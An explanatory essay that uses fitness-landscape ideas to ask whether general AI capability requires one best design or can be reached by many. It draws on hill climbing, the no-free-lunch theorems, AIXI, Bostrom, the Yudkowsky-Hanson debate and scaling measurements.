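# Does AI progress depend on one best design, or can many local maxima reach general capability?

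## What a local maximum is and what is being asked about AI

A local maximum is a design that scores higher than every design close to it. It may or may not be the global maximum, which is the highest-scoring design of all. The distinction comes from mathematics, and it matters in practice because people often improve designs step by step. They change one thing, keep the change if the result is better, and undo it otherwise. A search that follows this rule stops at the first local maximum it reaches, and whoever is searching can't tell from there whether a better design exists further away.

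Searches like this produce much of artificial intelligence. A computer adjusts the numbers inside one system until its errors stop falling. Engineers change the system's design and keep the changes that help, and companies stay with the approach that worked last year. Could such a search stop short of general capability? General capability here means competence across most of the cognitive tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones. The answer depends on the kind of search and on how much capability is enough, and a very small example shows why.

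### Three switches

The standard tool is the landscape, which the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932 to describe evolution and which physicists and computer scientists later adopted. Stadler's *Fitness Landscapes* defines a landscape as a set of possible designs, some notion of which designs are neighbours, and a function that gives each design a numerical score.

Take a device with three on/off switches. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, so that 001 has only the third switch on, and let two settings be neighbours if they differ in exactly one switch. The scores are these:

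| Setting | Score | Scores of its three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 100, 010 or 001 | 2 | 3, 4, 4 |
| 110, 101 or 011 | 4 | 2, 2, 6 |
| 111 | 6 | 4, 4, 4 |

The simplest search is hill climbing. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) describes the procedure for strings like these. The search checks all the neighbours, moves to the highest-scoring one if it beats the current setting, and repeats until no neighbour does. A search starting at 000 cannot move, since all three neighbours score 2. A search starting at 001, which scores lower than 000, moves to 101 or 011 and then to 111. Both 000 and 111 are local maxima, but only 111 is the global maximum.

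The basin of a maximum is the set of starting points from which a given search ends there. With the procedure above, 111 has a basin of seven settings, and the basin of 000 contains only 000. Basins depend on both the search and the landscape. Stadler distinguishes a climb that always takes the best neighbour from one that accepts any improvement. All three neighbours of 001 are improvements, including 000, so a climber at 001 that picks an improvement at random has a one-in-three chance of getting stuck at 000.

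To get from 000 to 111 one has to accept a loss. Every path passes through a setting with a single switch on, which means falling from 3 to 2. The general recipe is to find the lowest score on each path between two good designs and then choose the path whose lowest score is highest. The drop to that point is the barrier:

barrier from 000 to 111 = 3 − 2 = 1

In the other direction it is 6 − 2 = 4. Stadler calls the design at the lowest point of the best path a saddle point, after the pass between two mountains. A plateau is a region where neighbouring designs score about the same. The three settings that score 4 do not form a plateau, because no two of them are neighbours.

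Suppose the device only needs to score 3. Then both maxima are good enough, and getting stuck at 000 doesn't matter. If it needs to score 5, only 111 is good enough. General capability is also a level to reach rather than an optimum, so to tell whether local maxima in AI are a problem, we would need to know how high they are as well as whether they exist.

### An extra switch or an extra move

Suppose the device turns out to have a fourth switch, which has been off all along. The old settings keep their scores: 0000 scores 3, 1110 scores 6, and so on. With the new switch on, let 0001 score 3.5, 1001 score 3.8 and 1101 score 3.9, and let the other five settings score 1. The climber at 0000 is no longer stuck. It can go

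0000 (3) → 0001 (3.5) → 1001 (3.8) → 1101 (3.9) → 1100 (4) → 1110 (6)

and every step is an improvement. The fourth switch goes on at the start and off again near the end, and the final design does not use it. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, call this a detour bypass and observed it in measurements of a real protein. An extra dimension offers no guarantee, of course. Had 0001 scored 2.5, the climber would have stayed where it was.

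A landscape with randomly assigned scores gives a useful baseline for how common local maxima are. If a design has n neighbours, each of the n + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best of the group, so the chance that the design is a local maximum is 1/(n + 1). *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* (Srivastava, Louis and Martin, 2026) uses this argument and extends it to biological cases. With three switches, and so three neighbours, the chance is 1/4. With four it is 1/5, and with twenty it is 1/21. Adding a switch makes any given design less likely to be a local maximum, but it also doubles the number of designs, so the average number of local maxima still grows, from 2 with three switches to about 49,932 with twenty.

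Stadler reports a random landscape of twenty switches with 49,935 local optima, almost exactly the number expected. A physicist's model of a disordered magnet, also with twenty switches but with a score that sums contributions from pairs of switches, had only 70. Order in the scores matters far more here than the number of switches. In both landscapes the better optima also tended to have larger basins, so a climber starting at random is more likely to reach a good optimum than the number of optima alone would suggest.

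Another way to escape a local optimum is to keep the designs and their scores but change which moves count as a single step. For example, a hub village might have five outlying villages, each joined by road only to the hub. Every village must have a fire station or be next to one that does, and the fewer stations the better. Stations in all five outlying villages satisfy the rule. Removing any of them would leave its village without cover, and adding one at the hub would raise the total to six. Five is therefore a local optimum for a planner who can only add or remove one station at a time, even though a single station at the hub would cover every village. A planner who can also move a station can get from five to one. Moving one to the hub keeps the total at five, a step along a plateau, and the other four can then be removed one by one.

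This is an instance of a problem mathematicians call Dominating Set. *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring* (Gasse, Heinen and colleagues, 2026) proves that road networks without loops have no inferior local optima when stations can be moved. If stations can only be added or removed, all such networks outside one special family have them. The paper also constructs networks with loops that have inferior local optima even when stations can be moved. Terry Jones summed up the general lesson in 1995 as "one operator, one landscape", where an operator is a kind of change to a solution. According to *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017), a local optimum for one kind of change is usually not one for another, so a family of search methods switches to a different kind of change whenever it gets stuck.

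### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is represented as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a code for each word, and passes through layers of simple arithmetic. The weights determine how strongly each number affects the next layer. The architecture is the fixed part of the network, which consists of the number and size of its layers and how they connect.

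Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, called the loss, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. It repeats this with more examples, often for weeks. For a network that predicts text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece of text that came next, averaged over many pieces. A confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a confident mistake gives a large loss.

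Training tries to minimise loss, so machine-learning researchers write about local minima rather than maxima. The two are equivalent, because reversing the sign of the loss turns every minimum into a maximum at the same place, with the same neighbours and the same barriers, as Stadler notes for fitness and energy. This equivalence holds only for a single quantity with its sign reversed. A minimum of loss on text need not be a maximum of success at, say, running a laboratory, which is a different quantity.

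A large language model is a large neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of text. Most use an architecture called the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central component, attention, computes how much each position in a text should draw on every other position available to it.

### Four landscapes

When people say that AI is, or is not, at a local maximum, they may be talking about any of four landscapes.

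The smallest landscape is that of one network's weights. Each point is a complete list of weights, its neighbours differ from it very slightly, and the score is the negative of the loss. Because the weights vary continuously, a saddle point here is a level place from which the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, says that these landscapes usually have many local optima. It adds that training can escape some of them by accident because it estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at a time, which makes the estimate noisy. The large number of directions also helps.

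In the landscape of architectures, a neighbour might have one more layer or connect its layers differently, and its score is how well the network performs after training. Scoring a single neighbour therefore requires a whole climb in the landscape of weights. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had an AI agent test neighbours this way for about ten weeks. The agent changed an unusual image classifier one feature at a time, keeping each change that improved the result and reverting the rest, which, as they point out, is greedy hill climbing. Gains came quickly, then nearly stopped for several dozen experiments. They resumed after the researchers expanded what the agent could do, such as by letting it consult the literature and alter the code, while the underlying language model stayed the same. This was only one run,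 and several things changed at once. The stall also didn't prove that the agent was at a local maximum, because it had tried only some dozens of the endless possible changes.

A training recipe is the data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the schedule. Researchers have begun to automate hill climbing on recipes too. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program has a language model propose a change to a training script, trains for a fixed time, and accepts or rejects the change based on the resulting loss. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) added an outer loop that rewrites the search method, and the loss fell by 0.045 (give or take 0.030), compared with 0.009 for the original loop. The paper attributes the larger drop to new search methods that forced the model to try directions it usually avoided. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), Yu, Song and colleagues added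 a statistical model that predicts which candidates are worth testing. From the same starting point, this reduced the loss about 2.4 times as much as a language model working alone. They distinguish exploration, which tests candidates already within a search's reach, from discovery, which extends that reach, as the fourth switch did.

Finally, the landscape picture applies only loosely to whole research programmes. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. No small edit turns such a program into a neural network, so it is hard to say which designs are its neighbours. Scores also change with hardware prices and funding, whereas Stadler would reserve the word "landscape" for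 cases in which a design's score depends only on the design and stays roughly constant. A barrier still makes sense here as the period during which a new approach does worse than the established one. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that this period would now be short, because most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the laboratories already have computing power to give a new approach. This argument covers only the time needed to develop a new approach once somebody has identified it.

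A local maximum in one of these landscapes need not be one in another. If training has stalled, an engineer can add a layer, which adds new weights and so new directions, just as the fourth switch did. Changing the data instead changes the scores, so the point where training stalled may no longer be a local maximum. The statement that language models are a local maximum could therefore mean any of three things, each needing its own evidence: that no small change of architecture helps, that no change of recipe helps, or that the field will not accept a few years of worse results.

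### Three claims

The question of whether AI depends on one best design also contains three claims that can be true or false separately.

The weakest claim is that there is one best design. Even if that is true, other designs may be good enough. In the three-switch example, 111 is the single best setting, but 000 still works for anyone who needs a score of 3. The claim may also be false. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2025), in *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, give architecture search as an everyday example of a problem with several optima, because different architectures can reach the same performance.

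The claim that only designs near the best one reach general capability is much stronger. It puts the required level at 5 instead of 3. Every other kind of design would then have a level it could not pass, however much computing power or data it got, and a field that had settled on one of them would have to accept worse results before it could improve further. People who call language models a dead end usually mean something like this.

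Another claim is that every route passes through the same steps. A route is a sequence of designs, each reachable from the one before, that ends at the required level of capability. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks, for example, whether learning from very few examples is a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for general capability, or whether other strengths of language models, such as their broad knowledge, could make up for lacking that ability.

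Even when only one design is good enough, the routes to it need not share any intermediate steps. If the requirement is 5, only 111 meets it, but a search that accepts temporary losses can turn on the three switches in six different orders, and no intermediate setting is common to all six. In the four-switch version, a climber that starts at 0000 and accepts only improvements has exactly one route to 1110, and that route begins by turning on the fourth switch, which is off in the final design. A climber that starts at 0100 and always moves to the best neighbour never turns on the fourth switch. Whether a step is necessary therefore depends on where the search starts and whether it accepts losses.

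## The arguments for many routes and for a single route

The case for many routes begins with how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. It uses "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

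People meet the standard for AGI, and they are hardly the best possible design. A computer can process the text of several books in seconds, run faster on better hardware, and copy everything it has learned to another machine. Genewein and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that AI will stop at or near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. If the standard for AGI is well below the best possible performance, several kinds of design should be able to meet it.

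That last step needs more support than it usually gets. In the three-switch device, only one setting meets a required score of 5, even though the best score is 6. So we can't infer how many local maxima meet a requirement from how far it lies below the best score. We can't infer it from the human brain either, because the brain is a single example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns against reading much into that example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to the book. Beings who ask how likely intelligence was to evolve must live where it did evolve, however unlikely that was. So the existence of people shows that general capability is possible, but not how hard it is to reach.

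### Counting the routes

Bostrom argues that having several possible paths makes it more likely that one of them leads to superintelligence. The book describes five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in great detail and running a model of it on a computer), biological enhancement of human minds, brain–computer interfaces, and better-organised networks of people and machines. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom also divided the AI path. Programmers might borrow principles from the brain, work from mathematics, or rely on large amounts of computing power instead of understanding.

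How much do extra paths help? Suppose there are four routes and each has a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 1 − 0.24 = 0.76

If instead all four need the same missing idea, and any of them would work once it was found, they succeed or fail together and the chance that at least one works stays at 30%. Most real cases probably lie between these two. The table keeps each route's chance at 30% and varies how much of the uncertainty is shared.

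| Chance that somebody finds the shared idea | Chance that each route then works | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 76% |
| 75% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

With eight independent routes, the chance would rise to 94%. In the 50% row, it could never exceed 50%, however many routes there were. Finding out what the routes have in common is therefore more useful than listing more of them.

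Bostrom's five paths have much in common. Three of them start from human brains, which already have general intelligence, so they are relevant to superintelligence but provide little evidence about which machine designs can reach the human level. One of the three, brain implants, may not be a separate path. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an implant able to raise intelligence greatly would have to replace almost the whole brain. Anyone who could build such an implant could build AGI without putting it in a person's head.

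Whole brain emulation is the best candidate for an independent route. It requires very advanced scanning but, in Bostrom's view, no deep new theory, so it could succeed even if nobody finds the missing idea. But he expects attempts at emulation to contribute to brain-inspired AI before they succeed. Researchers disagree about whether emulation is a promising route. Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed experts on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation was chosen by 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors.

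Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: further scaling, a change of paradigm, large collectives of AGI systems, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The routes are compatible, and progress on one may speed up the others. Some obstacles would hinder only certain routes. For example, if large pretrained networks turn out to be insufficient, scaling would be hindered and a new paradigm would be the remedy. Other obstacles would hinder several routes at once, such as a deliberate slowdown or the lack of a good way to evaluate systems that outperform their human judges. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) proposes another common factor, the environments in which a system trains and works, and reframes the same four routes around it. If that is right, having four routes gives less protection against failure than their number suggests.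 Because all four begin at AGI, they also don't show that there is more than one way to reach it.

### One compact method

The opposing view is that general intelligence is a single thing that a designer either has or doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that a fairly simple core structure explains why minds can solve very different kinds of problems. Humans reached the moon with brains that had evolved for purposes other than rocket design. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that making stone tools and making spacecraft draw on the same underlying ability. Nate Soares, a colleague at the institute, expects an AI that acquires this ability to become good at many fields, such as physics and bioengineering, at about the same time.

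*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two hypotheses. It calls a method compact if it isn't made of many narrower methods. The compact hypothesis is that some such method works efficiently across real-world problems. The ensemble hypothesis is that any compact method is either hopelessly inefficient or not general, and that a general system works by selecting, generating and coordinating narrow specialists. A compact predictor that gets better at forecasting in one field should get better in others too, whereas an ensemble would have to learn each field.

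The essay suggests that the human brain looks more like an ensemble. Some people with brain damage can no longer tell faces apart but can still tell objects apart, and in a much rarer condition the reverse is true. Infants of six months distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better at human faces. A fully general face recogniser shouldn't narrow in this way. On the other side, in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision can take on other work, such as reading braille. The essay also allows that evolution may have settled on an ensemble early and then had no way to reach a compact design. The human brain would then be a local maximum, and poor evidence about what else is possible.

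Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, draws a different conclusion from the brain. The cortex, its outer part, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between the ancestors of chimpanzees and modern humans. Yet people with this one design, unmodified, went on to invent farming, science and computers. Nobody can yet explain how it works, so Byrnes argues that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system with it would take something like one consumer graphics card.

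An obvious reply is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that long-overlooked breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people were also slow to put wheels on suitcases. A better reply is that the algorithm may not be simple. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or nearly 0.8 gigabytes at two bits per letter. That is small compared with a large language model but enormous compared with the code that trains one, and it leaves room for many separate tricks. The size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be, but it doesn't show that the design has one central idea.

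Some of the dispute comes from not specifying what is supposed to be compact. A commenter on *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* noted that a system might handle every task with one process, have a fixed stock of specialised processes, or create specialised processes as it needs them. The author replied that "ensemble" had mostly meant the third kind. A cortex that starts out blank and grows circuits for faces, chess and the piano fits both that description and Byrnes's, because its learning process is compact but produces a collection of specialised circuits. The two sides still disagree about how much a better learner helps. The author expects it to pick up new fields faster, but not to become more accurate in all the old ones.

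None of this shows by itself that there is only one route. The essay defines the compact hypothesis in terms of a class of algorithms, which may have many members. Byrnes's argument, if it works, adds a route through the cortex algorithm. It supports a single route only if all the others fail, and Byrnes states as a belief, without arguing for it, that large language models will never reach general capability. Compactness does make a shared missing idea more plausible, which moves the estimate towards the bottom of the table.

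### Content and components

Starting in 2008, Yudkowsky debated these questions with the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a fast, local jump in capability that would take weeks or hours rather than years. Such a jump is easier to imagine if one team can find a method that nobody else has. Hanson thought capability came mostly from content, a very large stock of knowledge and skills that no single insight can replace. He admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and complained that AI researchers were too comfortable starting every project from scratch.

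Today's systems got their knowledge from what people had already written, not from hand entry. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a talk on language models, *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), describes generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis, a mechanised form of tradition. Shalizi notes that someone with the right access can measure how much each training document influenced a given response. Both sides can find support in language models. Working code to train a small one looks compact at a few hundred lines, but the weights of a large one, which hold what it learned from the text, fill hundreds of gigabytes.

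The record of AI research also partly fits Hanson's view. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year in image recognition, and at a similar or faster rate in language. Most of this came from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer, as we would expect if capability accumulates. But this is weak evidence against an undiscovered core, because existing methods would improve in much the same way whether or not a better one existed.

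If content is what matters, many learning designs should do about equally well when given the same content. That favours the argument for many routes, although every route would then depend on somebody producing the content. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as usual, but with all of its science dating from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. They call the general worry the abstraction barrier, meaning that a system trained mainly on human concepts may recombine them without being able to form new ones. People formed new concepts over centuries, by experimenting and by building on what earlier people had written. Byrnes would stress that human brains were capable of this, while Hanson would stress that people did not do it individually.

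AGI could also be an assembly of many parts. One conjecture is that it would need about five kinds of network block (including the Transformer), a few dozen classical algorithms for things like search and planning, and perhaps a dozen tools such as a theorem prover and a physics simulator. The result would be a local maximum that reaches general capability. It wouldn't be the best possible design, but it would probably come within a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency, and developers would keep its parts because they had invested so much in them. Genewein and colleagues consider a milder version plausible, in which developers reach AGI mostly by adding components to the present approach rather than by replacing it. An assembly can still have a bottleneck if, for example, no combination of existing parts can learn continually from experience, because every combination would then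 lack the same necessary part.

### What two formal results settle

Each side can cite a mathematical result that seems decisive. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, state that all search methods perform equally well on average across every possible objective. This looks like a proof that no general method can exist.

The three-switch device shows why. Suppose each of its eight settings scores either 0 or 1, and all 256 ways of assigning the scores are equally likely. Whatever a search has seen so far, the next untested setting has an even chance of scoring 1. So any search that never repeats a test has the same chance of having found a 1 after k tests:

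1 − (1/2)ᵏ

After three tests, that is 7/8. A hill climber does no better than someone who flips switches at random or someone who always moves toward low scores.

The theorem's conclusion depends on the averaging. If each switch instead adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the other switches are doing, 21 tests are enough to find the best of the 1,048,576 settings of twenty switches. One test has everything off, and the other twenty each have a single switch on. The best setting turns on all the switches that helped. The theorem applies only if shuffling a problem's scores among the designs always gives an equally likely problem. Yudkowsky has answered the claim that the theorems rule out general intelligence by arguing that the problems people care about are far from meeting this condition.

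*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* accepts that reality has structure and asks how much. It argues that the less structure a method can exploit, the more a general system should look like a collection of specialists. But a commenter pointed out that a domain can have a lot of structure and still need many methods, or have less and need only one. On a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes, a searcher who knows where the spikes are can exploit the plain very well but still has to deal with each one separately. A broad hill covered in random bumps is less predictable, yet a simple method that looks for the middle of the hill does about as well there as any method can. So the theorems show that a method can be general only with respect to some range of problems, but not whether the problems people face call for one method or for hundreds.

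AIXI looks like a proof of the opposite. Marcus Hutter, one of the DeepMind paper's authors, devised it as a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every environment that a computer program could generate as a hypothesis about the world. It gives simpler environments more weight at the start, updates the weights as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole mixture. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a matching measure of intelligence:

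intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. No agent scores higher on this measure than AIXI. The no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict this, because they weight all objectives equally, while AIXI gives more weight to simple environments.

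So there is one ideal agent once the language for measuring program length is fixed. It is the best on average, though a specialist can still beat it on a particular set of tests. More importantly, nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the calculation. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build an engine. Two AI designs could approach AIXI in very different ways, just as two engines with no parts in common can approach the same theoretical efficiency.

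Genewein and colleagues argue that the current practice of training a very large network to predict text resembles, within limits, the prediction half of AIXI, and that developers can add planning on top. They conclude that theory reveals no fundamental obstacle to taking this approach a long way, but they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. Although AIXI's formula is short, *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* classes AIXI as non-compact under its definition.

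### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Today's AI systems are useful, but theory does not settle whether they are on a route to general capability at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, thought researchers kept mistaking success on narrow problems for a first step towards intelligence. In a comparison associated with him, they were like someone who climbs a tree and reports steady progress towards the moon.

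In this comparison, each branch does bring the climber closer to the moon, so a search that accepts only improvements will keep climbing. But the treetop is a local maximum, and reaching the moon requires coming back down and building a rocket. A rising score on useful tasks therefore doesn't establish that a design can reach general capability. Critics of large language models make much the same point today.

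One answer to Dreyfus is the breadth of recent progress. The programs of the 1960s each did one thing, and skill at proving theorems in logic didn't help with translation. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. General capability requires breadth, so gains across such different tasks are better evidence of it than a higher score on one. They don't settle the matter, because proofs and repaired programs can be checked fairly reliably, while much of what people do can't be. The same researchers name learning on the job, very long tasks and robust planning as persistent weaknesses.

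The tree-climbing comparison also assumes that the tree can't change, but developers have already added tools, memory and reinforcement learning to systems that began as text predictors. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach won't reach AGI as it stands, and that researchers are trying to add what is missing. In the four-switch device, an extra switch turned a dead end into a route. Whether a new component does the same for a language model depends on the component, and Dreyfus could fairly answer that such additions only extend an approach that still can't reach general intelligence.

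AI that falls short of general capability can still write code, run experiments and help to look for a different design, whereas someone who climbs a tree learns nothing about rockets. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this help could reduce the setback if the current approach proves insufficient. It would make moving from one design to the next easier, even if today's systems are at a local maximum. But AI may not be able to help where the field needs it most. If the abstraction barrier is real, AI assistants would speed up the testing of ideas that people already have, but people would still have to come up with any missing idea.

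## Which observations would tell the two pictures apart

Six measurements could help show whether many kinds of design can reach general capability or only one can. Researchers can make them without building AGI, by picking any fixed level of performance and checking which designs reach it. As with the three switches, though, a result at a modest level may not hold at a higher one.

| Measurement | If there are many routes | If there is one route |
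|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct designs that pass a fixed level | Several | One, with close variants |
| Compute multiple between designs | Roughly constant as training grows | Grows, so the others fall further behind |
| Barriers | May be high, but most peaks are good enough | High between the stalled designs and the one that passes |
| Designs that have stalled | Slow, and more compute still helps | Have a ceiling below the level |
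| Share of starting points that succeed | Large | Small |
| Independence of the successes | Successes share no essential part | All successes share the same essential part |

### Counting the designs that pass

Counting designs requires first setting a rule for when two designs are distinct. Biologists face the same problem when they ask whether evolution has repeated itself. *Love the one you're with*, a study of adapting viruses, notes that two changes can match in a single letter of a gene, in the gene, or only in their effect on the organism, and that the amount of repetition found can differ greatly between these levels. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, call this specificity. Blubber, for example, is a more specific trait than insulation, and the looser the description, the more repetition one finds. Similarly, today's AI looks like a single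 route if all neural networks count as one design, but like thousands of routes if every change of layer counts as a new one.

The test can also mislead. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 standard tests of language models, known as benchmarks. They call a test saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score the test seems to allow. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

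saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = gap ÷ uncertainty

If the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 80% on a test of 10,000 questions, the formula gives an uncertainty of 5 points. The 10-point gap is twice that, so R is 2 and the index is 0.02. If the fifth model scores 88% instead, the index rises to 0.82. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

Scores of 50% and 48% would give an even higher index, 0.92, although half the questions remain unanswered. The index alone therefore can't show whether the models have reached the test's ceiling or stopped improving below it. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation, and warn that the test may still be the cause. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. A flawed test like this can make a capable design look stalled,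 and so hide a possible route to general capability. A saturated test has the opposite effect, because it makes unequal designs look equally capable.

### Comparing designs by compute

Two designs may both reach general capability, but one may need far more training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute multiple between designs as a function of scale. If the old design needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the multiple and may or may not change as C grows.

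A design that always needs the same multiple of another's compute reaches each level of capability later. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a design that needs ten times as much compute is about 20 months behind. A growing multiple is much worse. Suppose two designs start level, and each further step down in loss takes ten times as much compute with one and twenty times as much with the other. The multiple is 2 after one step, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. At some point nobody could afford to train the less efficient design any further, even if it has no strict ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer at one level of loss and 29 times as much at a lower one.

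These figures reflect how much work people have put into each design, as well as the design itself. Every network has settings that researchers choose by trial and error, such as how far to move the weights at each step, and a popular design gets more trials. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) compared ten optimizers after tuning all of them carefully. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives to the usual optimizer, AdamW, trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. With fair tuning the advantage shrank, and for models with 1.2 billion weights the alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast.

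Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they say undiscovered "golden" settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) raises the same concern about fitted curves in general, because better tuning could alter them substantially if large and small models respond to it differently. Tuning could easily account for a multiple of 1.4, but it could account for a multiple of 29 only if the LSTM has settings far better than any its users found in years of work, which is possible but less likely.

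Researchers usually try new designs at small scale first, but the ranking may change at larger scale. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compared image networks with activity in the brain's visual areas. After little training, a brain-inspired network called CORnet-S matched the brain better than Transformers built for images did, but with more training the Transformers could overtake it. That score measured resemblance to the brain rather than ability, but *Predictable Scaling* (2026) cites work by Tay and colleagues on language models in which the best architecture also changed with scale. A small trial can therefore reject a design that would have done better at larger scale. Trials at several sizes help because they show whether the gap between designs is growing or shrinking, but researchers still have to extrapolate to sizes that haven't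 been tested.

### Barriers and ceilings

The barrier between a stalled design and one that reaches general capability shows how hard it is to switch from the first to the second. When two designs both reach general capability, the barrier between them helps determine whether to count them separately. If it is close to zero, they may be two versions of one design.

A measured barrier is only an upper limit on the true one, because the definition refers to the best of all possible paths and researchers can test only some of them. A path they missed may avoid the drop, as the detour through the fourth switch does. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* that the mapped landscape of one bacterial gene has numerous peaks but also many uphill paths to the highest one.

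Whether a stalled design has a ceiling or is only slow is harder to measure, because the two can look identical for a long time. Here are the losses of two imaginary designs:

| Training compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design with a ceiling | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Slow design | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.08 | 1.96 |

Each improvement in the design with a ceiling is half the one before, so its loss never falls below 2. The slow design improves by 1/2, then 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so with enough compute the slow design passes any level. The two designs have the same loss at the first three measurements and differ by only 0.04 at the fourth, a gap that a little extra tuning could hide.

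A curve may also flatten for reasons unrelated to the design. No system can predict text perfectly, because people could often have written something else, so the loss of every design would level off at some minimum. Gundlach and colleagues put this minimum at 1.9 in their experiments and subtract it before comparing designs.

### Replaying the search

Finding the share of starting points that succeed requires running the search more than once. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this idea famous in 1989 by asking what would happen if we replayed the tape of life. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, draw on the philosopher John Beatty to point out that Gould described two different experiments. Restarting history from exactly the same state measures how much the outcome depends on chance,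 while changing the starting state slightly measures how much it depends on what came before.

Biologists run three kinds of evolution experiment with microbes, and each has a counterpart in AI. In a parallel replay, identical populations evolve separately under the same conditions. A researcher could likewise train copies of one network, with the same initial weights, on the same examples in different orders. In a historical difference experiment, biologists move populations with different pasts to a common environment. A researcher could similarly give different architectures the same data and the same test. In an analytic replay, biologists restart evolution from samples saved along the way to find out when an outcome became likely. A researcher could do the same with saved copies of a partly trained network.

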